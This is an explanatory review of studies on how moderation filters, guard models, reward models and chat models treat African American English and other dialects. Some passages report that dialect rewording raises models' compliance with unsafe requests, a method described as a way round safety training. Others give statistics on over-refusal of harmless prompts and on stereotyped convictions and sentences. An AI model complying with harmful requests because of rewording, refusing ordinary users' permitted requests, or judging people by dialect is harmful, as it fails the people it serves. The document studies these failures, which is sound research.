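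Kim and colleagues also tested two protections that act while an image is being made. PromptGuard adds a learned safety signal to the text of the request, and Safe Latent Diffusion steers the image itself away from harmful content. The researchers counted a harmless request as over-censored when the protection made the image match the request much less well. PromptGuard over-censored about 20 percent of SAE prompts and 44 percent of AAE prompts, while Safe Latent Diffusion over-censored fewer than 1 percent in any dialect. Indian English, which had little effect on the text filters, also doubled PromptGuard's rate, to 40 percent, so PromptGuard may be reacting to unfamiliar wording in general. The measure is crude, because an image can match its request less well for reasons other than censorship, such as a change of layout.

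### How many flagged prompts are harmful?

Nearly half the prompts in this audit were harmful, a much larger share than most services would see. The share matters because it determines how many flags are correct, a quantity known as precision. If *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, then

precision = (*p* × true positive rate) / (*p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate).

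Suppose NSFW-T screens 10,000 prompts in each variety, 5 percent of them harmful, and makes errors at the rates Kim and colleagues measured.

| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts flagged, out of 500 | 358 | 440 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 9,500 | 1,480 | 3,075 |
| Total flags | 1,838 | 3,515 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 19% | 13% |

Most flags are wrong in both varieties, but the filter blocks about twice as many harmless requests from AAE speakers. It stops 82 more harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE, but also wrongly flags nearly 1,600 more harmless ones. If only 1 percent of prompts were harmful, about 4 percent of the SAE flags and 3 percent of the AAE flags would be correct.

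A higher cut-off for AAE might remove much of this difference, because NSFW-T seems to score AAE prompts higher whether or not they are harmful. It would not work for Chicano English, where false positives rose by 28 points and detection rose by less than 5.

### Commercial services and social media posts

Photo captions contain few of the swear words and reclaimed slurs that older classifiers penalised, so OpenAI's near-perfect record on harmless captions is weak evidence about how its service treats everyday AAE. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used online comments and posts instead. Between March and August 2024, they sent five commercial moderation services more than five million queries drawn from four datasets of hateful and harmless text.

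The services wrongly flagged a lot of harmless text, especially in HateXplain, a collection of short posts. To find out why, the researchers examined a sample of 928 false positives from two of the datasets. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score, and then assigned each error to a category, one of which was dialect.

| Service | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, HateXplain | Sampled false positives attributed to dialect |
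|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 61.2% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 7% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 5% |

The last column confirms that all five services sometimes flagged harmless text because of dialect. It doesn't show how often they did so, because that depends on how much dialect the datasets contained. Google flagged so much harmless text of every kind that dialect could account for only a small part of it, so its 1 percent doesn't mean that its service treated dialect speakers better.

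Other causes were more common. Neutral statements that named a group made up 6 to 27 percent of the sampled errors, and slurs in harmless text made up 5 to 23 percent. The "-a" spelling of the n-word was among the five words or word groups that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on HateXplain. This suggests that the vocabulary problem found in 2019 persisted in at least one major commercial service five years later.

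Hartmann and colleagues also swapped identity terms while keeping the rest of each sentence the same. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most, and terms for Black people raised them comparatively little. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall. The experiment tested the effect of who a text mentions, not of its author's dialect, so a service could do well on it and still mishandle AAE.

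The services also missed a lot of hate that contained no slurs. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset of such statements, Perspective missed 75 percent of the hateful examples and Amazon Comprehend missed 52 percent. The same services flagged harmless posts about the groups this hate targets.

### Guard models and reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested newer systems on a narrower problem, the use of slurs. Each of their 300 posts, most of them from social media, contained one of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (against gay men) or the b-word (against women). At least five members of the community targeted by the slur judged whether each use was reclaimed, meaning proud or affectionate, or derogatory, while imagining that the post's author belonged to their community. A majority judged the use to be reclaimed in about 59 percent of the posts.

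Four of the systems were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the research institute AllenAI. Chance and Chang also tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and used Perspective as a baseline. They measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

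Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the highest score was 0.04. A program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59 percent of the time. Only two systems beat that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 also flagged many reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word, nearly always as hate. Meta's policy for that category covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. Affectionate use between friends does neither, so flagging it departs from the policy of the model's own developer. OpenAI's system often gave reclaimed posts raised scores for hate or harassment, while many derogatory posts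 with the b-word scored close to zero for hate. Whether a raised score leads to removal depends on the platform's cut-off.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models. The annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community, but Llama Guard and WildGuard had only the text. AllenAI designed WildGuard to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. Chance and Chang also counted any flag from Llama Guard as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although a post can break a rule for other reasons. With only 100 posts per slur, the figures are uncertain, but the small sample is unlikely to explain why WildGuard cleared none of the reclaimed posts.

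Reclaimed slurs are also distinct from dialect. The f-word and the b-word have reclaimed uses well beyond AAE, and most AAE sentences contain no slur. The n-word results are the most relevant to AAE. They show that current guard models can misread a familiar part of AAE vocabulary, but the study could not measure a dialect effect because it had no SAE versions of the posts.

### Does grammar alone make a difference?

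The studies from 2019 to 2022 mostly did not measure the effect of AAE grammar. Two later studies come closer to isolating grammar by using Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites SAE text using 189 grammar rules from different English dialects. For example, it can change "will join forces" to "finna join forces" while leaving most of the vocabulary unchanged.

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used it to put statements from ToxiGen into ten English dialects. Three small language models then rated each statement's toxicity. Judged against human ratings, all three were most accurate on SAE, but their accuracy on the dialects was only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average. This difference in accuracy doesn't show whether the models rated dialect as more toxic or less. The models also agreed with the human ratings only about half the time across the full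 study, which covered 60 varieties of ten language groups.

Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *DIA-HARM*, examined detectors of disinformation. A false positive in this setting is a true statement labelled as fake. The researchers converted texts from nine existing datasets into 50 English dialects, producing about 195,000 samples, and tested 16 detectors. They reported F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate:

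F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate).

When detectors trained only on SAE met human-written text in dialect, F1 typically fell by 1.4 to 3.6 points. One model, which had previously learned from tweets about COVID-19, improved by 11.4 points, probably because the SAE test articles were unlike the tweets it knew. The direction of the errors depended on both the text and the training:

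| Detectors and text | Main effect of dialect | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on SAE, human-written text | More disinformation missed in 33 of 50 dialects | +1.4 points |
| Trained on SAE, AI-written text | More true text flagged in all 50 dialects | +0.6 points |
| Trained on SAE and dialect | More true text flagged in all 50 dialects | +11.3 points |
| Chat models without special training | More true text flagged in all 48 dialects tested | +8.3 points |

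A few models account for much of the larger averages. Among the detectors trained on both SAE and dialect, an older design called dEFEND had a rise of 43.5 points. The chat models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, and some often gave no verdict on dialect text, so their results are a poor guide to today's leading models.

Lucas and colleagues also analysed 31,189 errors that they attribute to dialect. False alarms outnumbered missed disinformation by more than six to one. The detector's confidence was above 0.95 in 81 percent of the false alarms, so a slightly higher cut-off would not remove most of them. Twitter posts made up a third of the test data but 72 percent of the false alarms, which suggests that short, informal texts are most at risk.

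How well these results apply to real speakers depends on the quality of the converted text. Multi-VALUE reports that native speakers accepted more than 95 percent of its output. But some examples in DIA-HARM look doubtful, such as "Our democracys are". An automated check of whether each change suited its dialect gave an average score of only 0.20 for human-written text and 0.10 for AI-written text. Lucas and colleagues regard their findings as a lower bound, because real dialect also differs from SAE in vocabulary and style. But the findings could also overstate the problem, because a program may combine features that no speaker would use together and so confuse a detector more than real dialect does. The question remains open because there is no dataset of disinformation written by people in their own nonstandard dialect.

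### The end of Perspective

Perspective, the service behind many of the older findings, will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool, and it is not offering direct help with moving to another one. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the *New York Times*.

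Perspective's closure will leave its treatment of AAE unexplained. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. They found that outsiders could measure how much it over-flagged AAE but could not trace the cause, because Jigsaw never documented who had labelled the training data or how. Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. The Perspective scores that Sap and colleagues published in 2019 therefore describe only one version of the service. To keep some record, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts.

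No single product is replacing Perspective. The forum software company Discourse, which had a Perspective plugin, now directs its users to a plugin that runs on general language models. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, so an audit may soon be out of date. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and its documentation warns that the model scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

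Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the operator supply a written policy along with the text. A platform could write a policy that protects dialect and reclaimed language, but Chance and Chang's results suggest that models don't reliably apply such distinctions. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues ran matched dialect pairs through these two models or WildGuard, so these audits don't show whether any of the three over-flags AAE less than Perspective did.

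## Do reward models prefer standard English?

Researchers have found that reward models prefer SAE to AAE when software produces the AAE text, but not consistently when people write it. In one study, all 17 reward models scored SAE replies higher than the same replies converted into AAE by software. On pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 scored the AAE version higher. Even a small gap could matter because, unlike a guard model's mistake, which affects one exchange, a reward model's bias can affect every reply of a chat model trained with it.

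### From pairwise choices to a trained chat model

The usual formula for the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B, 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), is the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair that a judge has labelled, developers use it to calculate a loss,

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply),

and adjust the reward model to make it smaller. The loss is 0.69 when the two replies score the same, 0.31 when the chosen reply leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one point.

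The labels record which reply the judges preferred, but not their reasons. Suppose judges see many pairs of equally good replies, one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in another dialect, and pick the SAE reply 55 percent of the time. The reward model's loss is then lowest when it scores SAE replies 0.2 points higher, because log(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2.

Developers next train the chat model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that reached its optimum would give each reply a new probability proportional to

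(old probability) × e^(r/β).

A small gap in scores can therefore have a large effect. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original chat model answers 20 percent of AAE prompts in AAE. Scoring SAE replies 0.2 points higher multiplies the odds of an SAE reply by e², or about 7.4, and the share of AAE replies falls to about 3 percent. With β at 1, the share would fall only to 17 percent. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but aren't estimates of the real effect. If AAE replies scored higher, the same mechanism would make AAE more common.

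Both formulas depend only on differences between the scores of replies to the same prompt. If a reward model takes half a point off every reply to an AAE prompt, the half point cancels out and the chat model learns the same thing it would have learned without the deduction.

### Accuracy on converted text

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 publicly available reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Five of them are chat models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that uses the labelled pairs without building a separate reward model. Researchers can still obtain a score from such a model by measuring how much more likely a reply became during training:

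score = log(probability after training / probability before training).

The test items came from RewardBench, a standard collection in which each prompt has a better and a worse reply. Mire and colleagues removed items containing computer code, which left 1,843, and converted the prompts and replies into AAE with 20 rules. Ten rules change grammar, for example by dropping the copula, and in an earlier study three AAE speakers judged each at least 91 percent accurate. The other ten change spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated their output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness.

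On the SAE items, the reward models scored the better reply higher 70 to 89 percent of the time. All 17 models were less accurate on the converted items, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or about 74 extra mistakes in 1,843 items. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Some of these mistakes involved safety. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above the reply "1234" in the SAE version, but scored "1234" higher after conversion. Another prompt asked how to "kill the lights" in a room. After conversion, a model scored a refusal above instructions for using the light switch.

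Both replies to each converted prompt were in AAE, so deducting the same amount from every AAE reply would not have changed a model's accuracy. But conversion didn't alter both replies equally. In one pair, the reply "1234" had no words to convert, while the refusal became a paragraph with phrases such as "deh owner of deh device". In another, the correct answer to a division problem became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", while the wrong answer, "22.5", stayed the same. In such pairs, a model that deducted a little for each altered word could choose the worse reply.

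Reward models are also sensitive to changes unrelated to dialect. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models lost substantial accuracy after minor rewording, and some fell well below chance. Mire and colleagues did not test SAE text with a comparable number of typos, so the 4-point drop they found may partly reflect this general sensitivity.

They suggest that a shortage of AAE in the training data is a partial cause. The public datasets behind these models had average AAE scores of only 0.05 to 0.08 on the Blodgett estimator, which uses vocabulary to measure how closely a text matches AAE. With so few examples, the models can't have learned much about AAE directly from judges' choices between dialects, so a reward model would have to rely on what it had learned from other text.

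### Converted and human-written pairs give different answers

To test whether reward models prefer one dialect, Mire and colleagues compared the score of each SAE text with that of its AAE counterpart. They used the converted RewardBench replies and 2,365 human-written pairs, most of which consist of an AAE tweet and a crowdworker's SAE version of it.

They report each model's preference as Cohen's *d*. For paired scores, *d* is usually the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the table, a positive *d* means SAE scored higher.

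| | Converted RewardBench | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | SAE | AAE |
| Source of the other version | Software rules | People |
| Type of text | Chatbot replies to prompts | Mostly tweets, with no prompt |
| Average AAE score of the SAE text | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Average AAE score of the AAE text | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Models that scored SAE higher | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 |
| Models that scored AAE higher | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 (9 significantly) |
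| Range of *d* | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

(The AAE scores for RewardBench are those of the better replies.)

The preference for SAE is strong on the converted text. If the score differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.44 means that the SAE version scored higher in about 67 percent of pairs, and a *d* of 1.03 means that it scored higher in about 85 percent. Under the same assumption, the model that most favoured AAE on the human-written pairs scored the AAE version higher in about 74 percent of them.

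The converted text is a poor stand-in for AAE. The estimator still classed it as mostly white-aligned and gave it a far lower AAE score than the human-written AAE. Some of the spelling rules produced words that no speaker would recognise, turning "ways to manage" into "wase to manned" and "lines of credit" into "lans of credit". A reward model that gives the converted text lower scores may be responding to garbled words rather than to AAE.

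Another possible explanation is the direction of translation. The SAE text is the original in the converted dataset, while the AAE text is the original in the human-written one. A general preference for original text over reworked text would favour SAE in the first dataset and AAE in the second, even if dialect itself had no effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because six models significantly favoured the reworked SAE versions in the human-written dataset.

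The human-written pairs have weaknesses too. A reward model normally scores a reply to a prompt, but Mire and colleagues had to leave the prompt blank and score tweets as if they were replies. This may particularly affect DPO models, whose scores add up over every word and so may depend on length. The three models that most favoured AAE were all DPO models.

The models that favour SAE most also differ between the two datasets. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the smallest SAE advantage of the 17 models on converted text (0.44) but the largest on human-written pairs (0.34). A developer who used converted text to choose the fairest reward model would have picked the one that most favoured SAE over human-written AAE.

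Mire and colleagues also correlated each text's AAE score with its reward. On the human-written texts, 9 of the 17 models gave lower rewards to texts with more AAE and 8 gave higher rewards, with correlations from −0.32 to 0.38. This comparison is less controlled than the one between pairs, because texts with more AAE may also differ in subject.

### Would training steer conversations toward SAE?

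A chat model could answer an AAE prompt in AAE or in SAE. To find out which choice training would encourage, Mire and colleagues gave the reward models each converted prompt with both versions of the reply. All 17 scored the SAE reply higher (effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85), and they did so again when the prompt was in SAE (0.39 to 0.96).

The preference for SAE was slightly weaker after an AAE prompt in 13 of the 17 models, which suggests a small tendency to match the user's dialect. But the preference never reversed. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to answer in SAE regardless of how the user writes.

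This test used the same converted replies, so the models may have been penalizing garbled text here as well. Mire and colleagues had no human-written AAE replies to the prompts. The scores they measured show an incentive to avoid converted AAE, but they did not train a chat model on those scores to see how it would respond to that incentive.

### The same answer to a question in two dialects

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The items were 1,200 reasoning problems in SAE and AAE. Unlike Mire and colleagues, Yang changed only the dialect of the question and kept the correct answer the same. The score gap was

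gap = (score of the answer after the SAE question) − (score of the answer after the AAE question).

Eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant gap. Five gave the answer a higher score after the SAE question and three after the AAE question. The average gap also changed direction with the task:

| Task | Average gap | Higher score after |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | SAE question |
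| Mathematics | +0.04 | No significant difference |
| Logic | −0.08 | AAE question |
| Planning | −0.14 | AAE question |

All these effects were small, with *d* no larger than 0.25. The averages combine models whose scores have very different ranges, so the models with the widest ranges affect the averages more.

The gap can change direction even between closely related models. The research institute Ai2 built two reward models on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the base version had a gap of +0.41, and the one built on the version trained to follow instructions had a gap of −0.19.

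Yang concludes that reward models are too inconsistent to correct the dialect gaps that arise earlier in training. But the gaps in reward scores would not necessarily teach a chat model to favour either dialect. Each gap is the difference between the same answer's scores under two prompts, whereas training compares different answers to one prompt. If every answer to an AAE question scores 0.4 points lower than it would for the standard English version, the 0.4 cancels out when those answers are compared. The gap would affect training only if it were larger for some answers than for others, which can't be measured with one answer per question.

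Yang also scored isolated tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, as answers to a single prompt, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens appeared only in the AAE texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Nine of the ten models gave the AAE tokens a higher average score than the SAE tokens, with an average *d* of 0.24 across all ten.

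This result counts against the idea that reward models simply score AAE vocabulary lower, but it is weak evidence that they prefer AAE, because the tokens were not matched for meaning. "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect, and an informal word may suit the question's tone better.

### Preference training and prejudice about speakers

A reward model scores replies, but a chat model's output can also reflect judgments about the writer. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested 12 language models for such judgments. They gave each model a text in African American English or Standardized American English and asked what kind of person would say it, without mentioning race. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy" for the two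 dialects.

The models associated African American English (AAE) with more negative adjectives than people have associated with African Americans in any published experiment, including one from 1933. Each of eight AAE features, including habitual *be* and the missing copula, triggered the stereotypes on its own. Neither random errors in Standard American English text nor a general bias against dialects explained the effect.

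The associations also affected hypothetical decisions. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports trials in which the defendant's statement was the only evidence. The models chose to convict in 68.7 percent of cases when the statement was in AAE and 62.1 percent when it was in SAE. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 percent of AAE cases and 22.8 percent of SAE cases.

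To see whether preference training helps, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. They rated each model's strongest associations from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans by name | −0.22 | 1.05 | Significant |
| Shown AAE text, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 | Not significant |

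GPT-3.5 described African Americans as "brilliant" and "passionate" when asked directly, but still associated African American English with "lazy" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues write that preference training widens the gap between open and hidden prejudice. The gap grew because open prejudice shrank, while hidden prejudice did not clearly worsen. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

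Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found similar prejudice in ten newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. They presented two writers side by side, one using standard German and the other using one of seven regional dialects, and asked the models to make decisions about them. In one scenario, a model had to send one writer to a job stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. The decisions matched stereotypes about dialect speakers in nearly every test. On questions about education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice more than 95 percent of the time.

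Some of these choices are more harmful than others. Sending a dialect writer to look for a home in the countryside also counted as stereotypical, but it may reflect where German dialects are most common. Assigning the writer to work that requires less education on the basis of a Wikipedia passage is harder to defend. Bui and colleagues also gave the models standard German with random errors. On every trait except friendliness, the models associated dialect with the stereotype more strongly than they did the error-filled text, although the difference was not significant for every model.

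Bui and colleagues found that models usually showed more bias when told that a writer used dialect than when shown dialect text. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models were much more positive about African Americans when the prompt named the group. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models not to disparage racial groups but have paid little attention to dialect speakers as a group. Neither study tested this explanation, and Bui and colleagues did not compare models before and after preference training.

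Comparing two texts directly may also increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. When the models rated each tweet separately, they generally gave the SAE versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. When they rated both versions together, the differences mostly grew. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52 percent on average, and its side-by-side scores for being articulate averaged 3.31 for SAE and 1.83 for AAE.

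Side-by-side comparison may not generally increase the bias, since it did not do so consistently in additional tests on other Llama models. The main Llama model also refused about 40 percent of the requests to rate a single tweet, compared with 11 percent of the side-by-side requests, so its two sets of ratings don't cover the same tweets.

The finding matters for reward models because they are trained on side-by-side choices, which developers increasingly have language models make. A model that judges AAE more harshly in direct comparisons could pass that bias on to the reward model. Kondapally and colleagues did not test this, and pairs that differ in dialect are probably rare in preference data because AAE is rare there.

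Prejudice against speakers of a dialect doesn't necessarily lead to lower reward scores for text in that dialect. Chat models rated the AAE versions in the 2,019 tweet pairs as less intelligent and less articulate. The same collection of tweets supplied most of the human-written pairs in the study by Mire and colleagues, and most of the 17 reward models in that study scored AAE higher on those tweets. The two studies used different models, so they don't show whether a single model can rate AAE as less intelligent and still give it a higher reward.

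### What "reward models penalise dialect" can mean

There is good evidence that reward models judge replies less accurately, and score them lower, after software has converted them into AAE. It has not been established that the same is true of AAE as people write it. A fair test would compare replies that AAE speakers wrote to ordinary prompts with SAE replies of equal quality, with neither set adapted from the other.

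Such a test would also have to report the gap in points. Mire and colleagues report *d*, which can be the same for gaps of 0.02 and 2 points, even though these would have very different effects on a chat model. The gap in points would still show only an incentive, so to measure the effect, researchers would have to train a chat model on the scores and count its AAE replies before and after.

The studies of prejudice tested language models' judgments of speakers, not reward scores, so they don't show that reward models are prejudiced against people. A lower score for AAE replies also doesn't show that users are worse off, since some AAE speakers may prefer a chatbot to answer in SAE. The lower accuracy on converted text is a more direct concern, because a chat model trained on mistaken scores could give AAE speakers less helpful or less safe answers in either dialect.

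## Do chat models refuse dialect speakers more often?

Researchers have barely tested whether chat models refuse people more often when they write in a nonstandard dialect. The few direct comparisons of AAE and SAE found small differences, but they covered only a handful of models and used no requests written by AAE speakers. There is stronger evidence that some models refuse more often when users state an identity, for example by saying that they are Black or have little education. That is a separate problem, because people can state an identity in any dialect.

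### Hard and soft refusals

In a hard refusal, the model declines outright, as in "I cannot fulfill this request", while in a soft refusal it evades the task, for example by changing the subject or asking the user to explain further.

Researchers count refusals in different ways, and the choice can change the result. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) searched for replies that opened with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", a method that misses many soft refusals. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) checked whether a reply contained anything that would help with the request, so it counts nonsense as a refusal but not an apology followed by instructions.

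Soft refusals are especially hard to interpret in studies of dialect. A model that asks a user to rephrase may be avoiding the topic, or it may not have understood. The user gets no answer either way, but developers would need to make safety training less cautious to fix avoidance and add more dialect to the training data to fix misunderstanding.

### Dialect compared with a stated identity

Haq and Saldías made the most detailed comparison in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). They took 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, a collection of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia such as *Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of*. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, for a one-sentence response to each prompt under six conditions.

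In three conditions, the instruction was in SAE and followed a one-line biography of a male sales executive who was Black, white or Singaporean. The other three had no biography, and the instruction was in SAE, AAE or Singlish (Colloquial Singaporean English). The AAE version began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The unfinished sentence was in standard English in all six conditions.

Qwen never refused, so the results below are all from Gemma. Each row covers 2,201 prompts.

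| Condition | Hard refusals | Soft refusals | Soft refusal rate | Total refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 7 | 630 | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Stated white identity | 15 | 440 | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Stated Singaporean identity | 6 | 408 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| AAE instruction, no biography | 3 | 116 | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Singlish instruction, no biography | 2 | 16 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Plain SAE instruction, no biography | 5 | 95 | 4.3% | 4.5% |

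Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. They suggest that safety training makes models react to explicit identity words such as "Black" but not to dialect that signals the same identity. Gemma refused far less often with the AAE instruction than with the stated Black identity.

The plain SAE condition undermines this reading for AAE. Unlike the stated-identity prompts, the AAE prompts used dialect and had no biography. The plain SAE prompts also had no biography, and Gemma refused slightly fewer of them than of the AAE prompts, so dropping the biography is enough to explain the whole fall in refusals.

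The same problem affects the statistical analysis. Haq and Saldías report that "implicit" prompts multiply the odds of refusal by about 0.016. But the analysis counts the plain SAE control as an implicit condition and uses the white user as the reference group. The estimate therefore compares a prompt containing a white user's biography with one containing no biography, and neither prompt contains any dialect. They estimate that the refusal rate for AAE itself is 0.6 percentage points higher than for the control.

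In the raw counts, the AAE rate is 0.9 points higher than the plain SAE rate. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.4 points lower to 2.1 points higher, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a small increase. A paired analysis would be more precise, but it requires the number of prompts that Gemma refused in only one version, which these totals don't show.

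With the Singlish instruction, however, Gemma refused 18 prompts, compared with 100 with the plain SAE one. That gap is too large to put down to chance, but Haq and Saldías used only one wording for each dialect. The Singlish instruction asked for "one short sentence answer", which may have made the task clearer. Separating the effect of dialect from the effect of wording would require several wordings in each dialect.

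Few of Gemma's refusals look like safety decisions, and only 38 of the 1,743 were hard refusals. The researchers found refusals by searching for set phrases such as "please provide" and "provide the full prompt", but asking for the full prompt is a sensible response to an unfinished sentence. Two reviewers checked 504 replies and almost always agreed with the search. Their check confirms that Gemma failed to complete those sentences, but it doesn't explain why.

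Haq and Saldías answer that the unfinished sentences were the same in every condition, so Gemma should have needed clarification equally often in each. They found 706 prompts that Gemma completed in some conditions but not in others. This is good evidence that the introduction changed Gemma's behaviour, but the cause may not be a safety mechanism. A biography may make the prompt look like the start of a conversation, where a question is a natural reply. For example, Gemma ended one answer to the Black user with "Good luck with your sales work".

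The effect of stated race is harder to attribute to something else, because the Black and white biographies differed by only one word. The white biography raised the refusal rate by 16 points over plain SAE, and changing "White" to "Black" raised it by another 8. Most of the increase therefore came from having a biography at all.

The researchers also argue that dialect users receive less sanitised answers. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that a reply expressed a negative view of the people it described, then subtracted the probability for the original Wikipedia text. The difference was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish than in the plain SAE condition. These are small shifts on a scale from 0 to 1.

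### Other tests with dialect text

Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and recorded how often they refused. Llama-3.1-8B refused 42 percent of requests containing an AAE tweet and 39 percent of those containing the SAE version, usually citing policies against profiling or judging individuals. The other two models almost never refused.

These were refusals to judge a tweet, not to help its author. The tweets also differ in more than dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, searched the same collection for common swear words and found that the AAE tweet had more of them than its SAE version more than 10 percent of the time. The crowdworkers who wrote the SAE versions were told to keep swear words other than the n-word, but often dropped them. They were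 also told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, which made the SAE versions more formal. Differences like these could easily produce a three-point gap.

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested models on 12,500 harmless and 12,500 harmful Singlish prompts, made by putting posts from Singaporean online forums into conversational templates. Llama 3-8B refused only 0.6 percent of the harmless prompts, but it also refused only 15.6 percent of the harmful ones. The set has no standard English versions of the prompts, so these figures can't show whether Singlish raised or lowered either rate.

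The study does show how training can create over-refusal. Lim and colleagues trained a related model, SEA-Lion, to refuse harmful Singlish prompts. When the last stage of training included both harmful and harmless prompts, the model refused 99.6 percent of harmful prompts and 1.0 percent of harmless ones. When that stage included only harmful prompts, the model refused 99.3 percent of harmful prompts and 30.6 percent of harmless ones. A model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on harmful prompts alone refused 69.4 percent of harmless prompts.

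If every training prompt is harmful, refusing always reduces the loss, so training does not teach the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A developer who collected only abusive examples of a dialect could therefore make a model refuse its ordinary speakers. Lim and colleagues did not test whether the extra refusals were limited to Singlish or extended to standard English.

### Harmful requests in dialect

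There is more evidence on harmful requests, where a lower refusal rate means weaker protection. Xie and colleagues wrote 440 unsafe requests and reworded each in 20 ways, including one they call "uncommon dialects". They tested eight models on the reworded versions. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Original wording | Uncommon dialects | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 44% | 35% |
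| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 25% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 45% | 36% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 14% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 34% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 67% | 69% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 80% | 69% |

Dialect raised compliance by 10 points or more in three models and changed it by 6 points or less in the other five. Misspellings had much less effect than dialect on GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and OpenChat, so odd spelling alone probably doesn't explain their results. But technical terms raised GPT-4o's compliance by 19 points, more than dialect did, so its safeguards were sensitive to several kinds of rewording. All dialects were grouped into one category, so there is no separate result for AAE.

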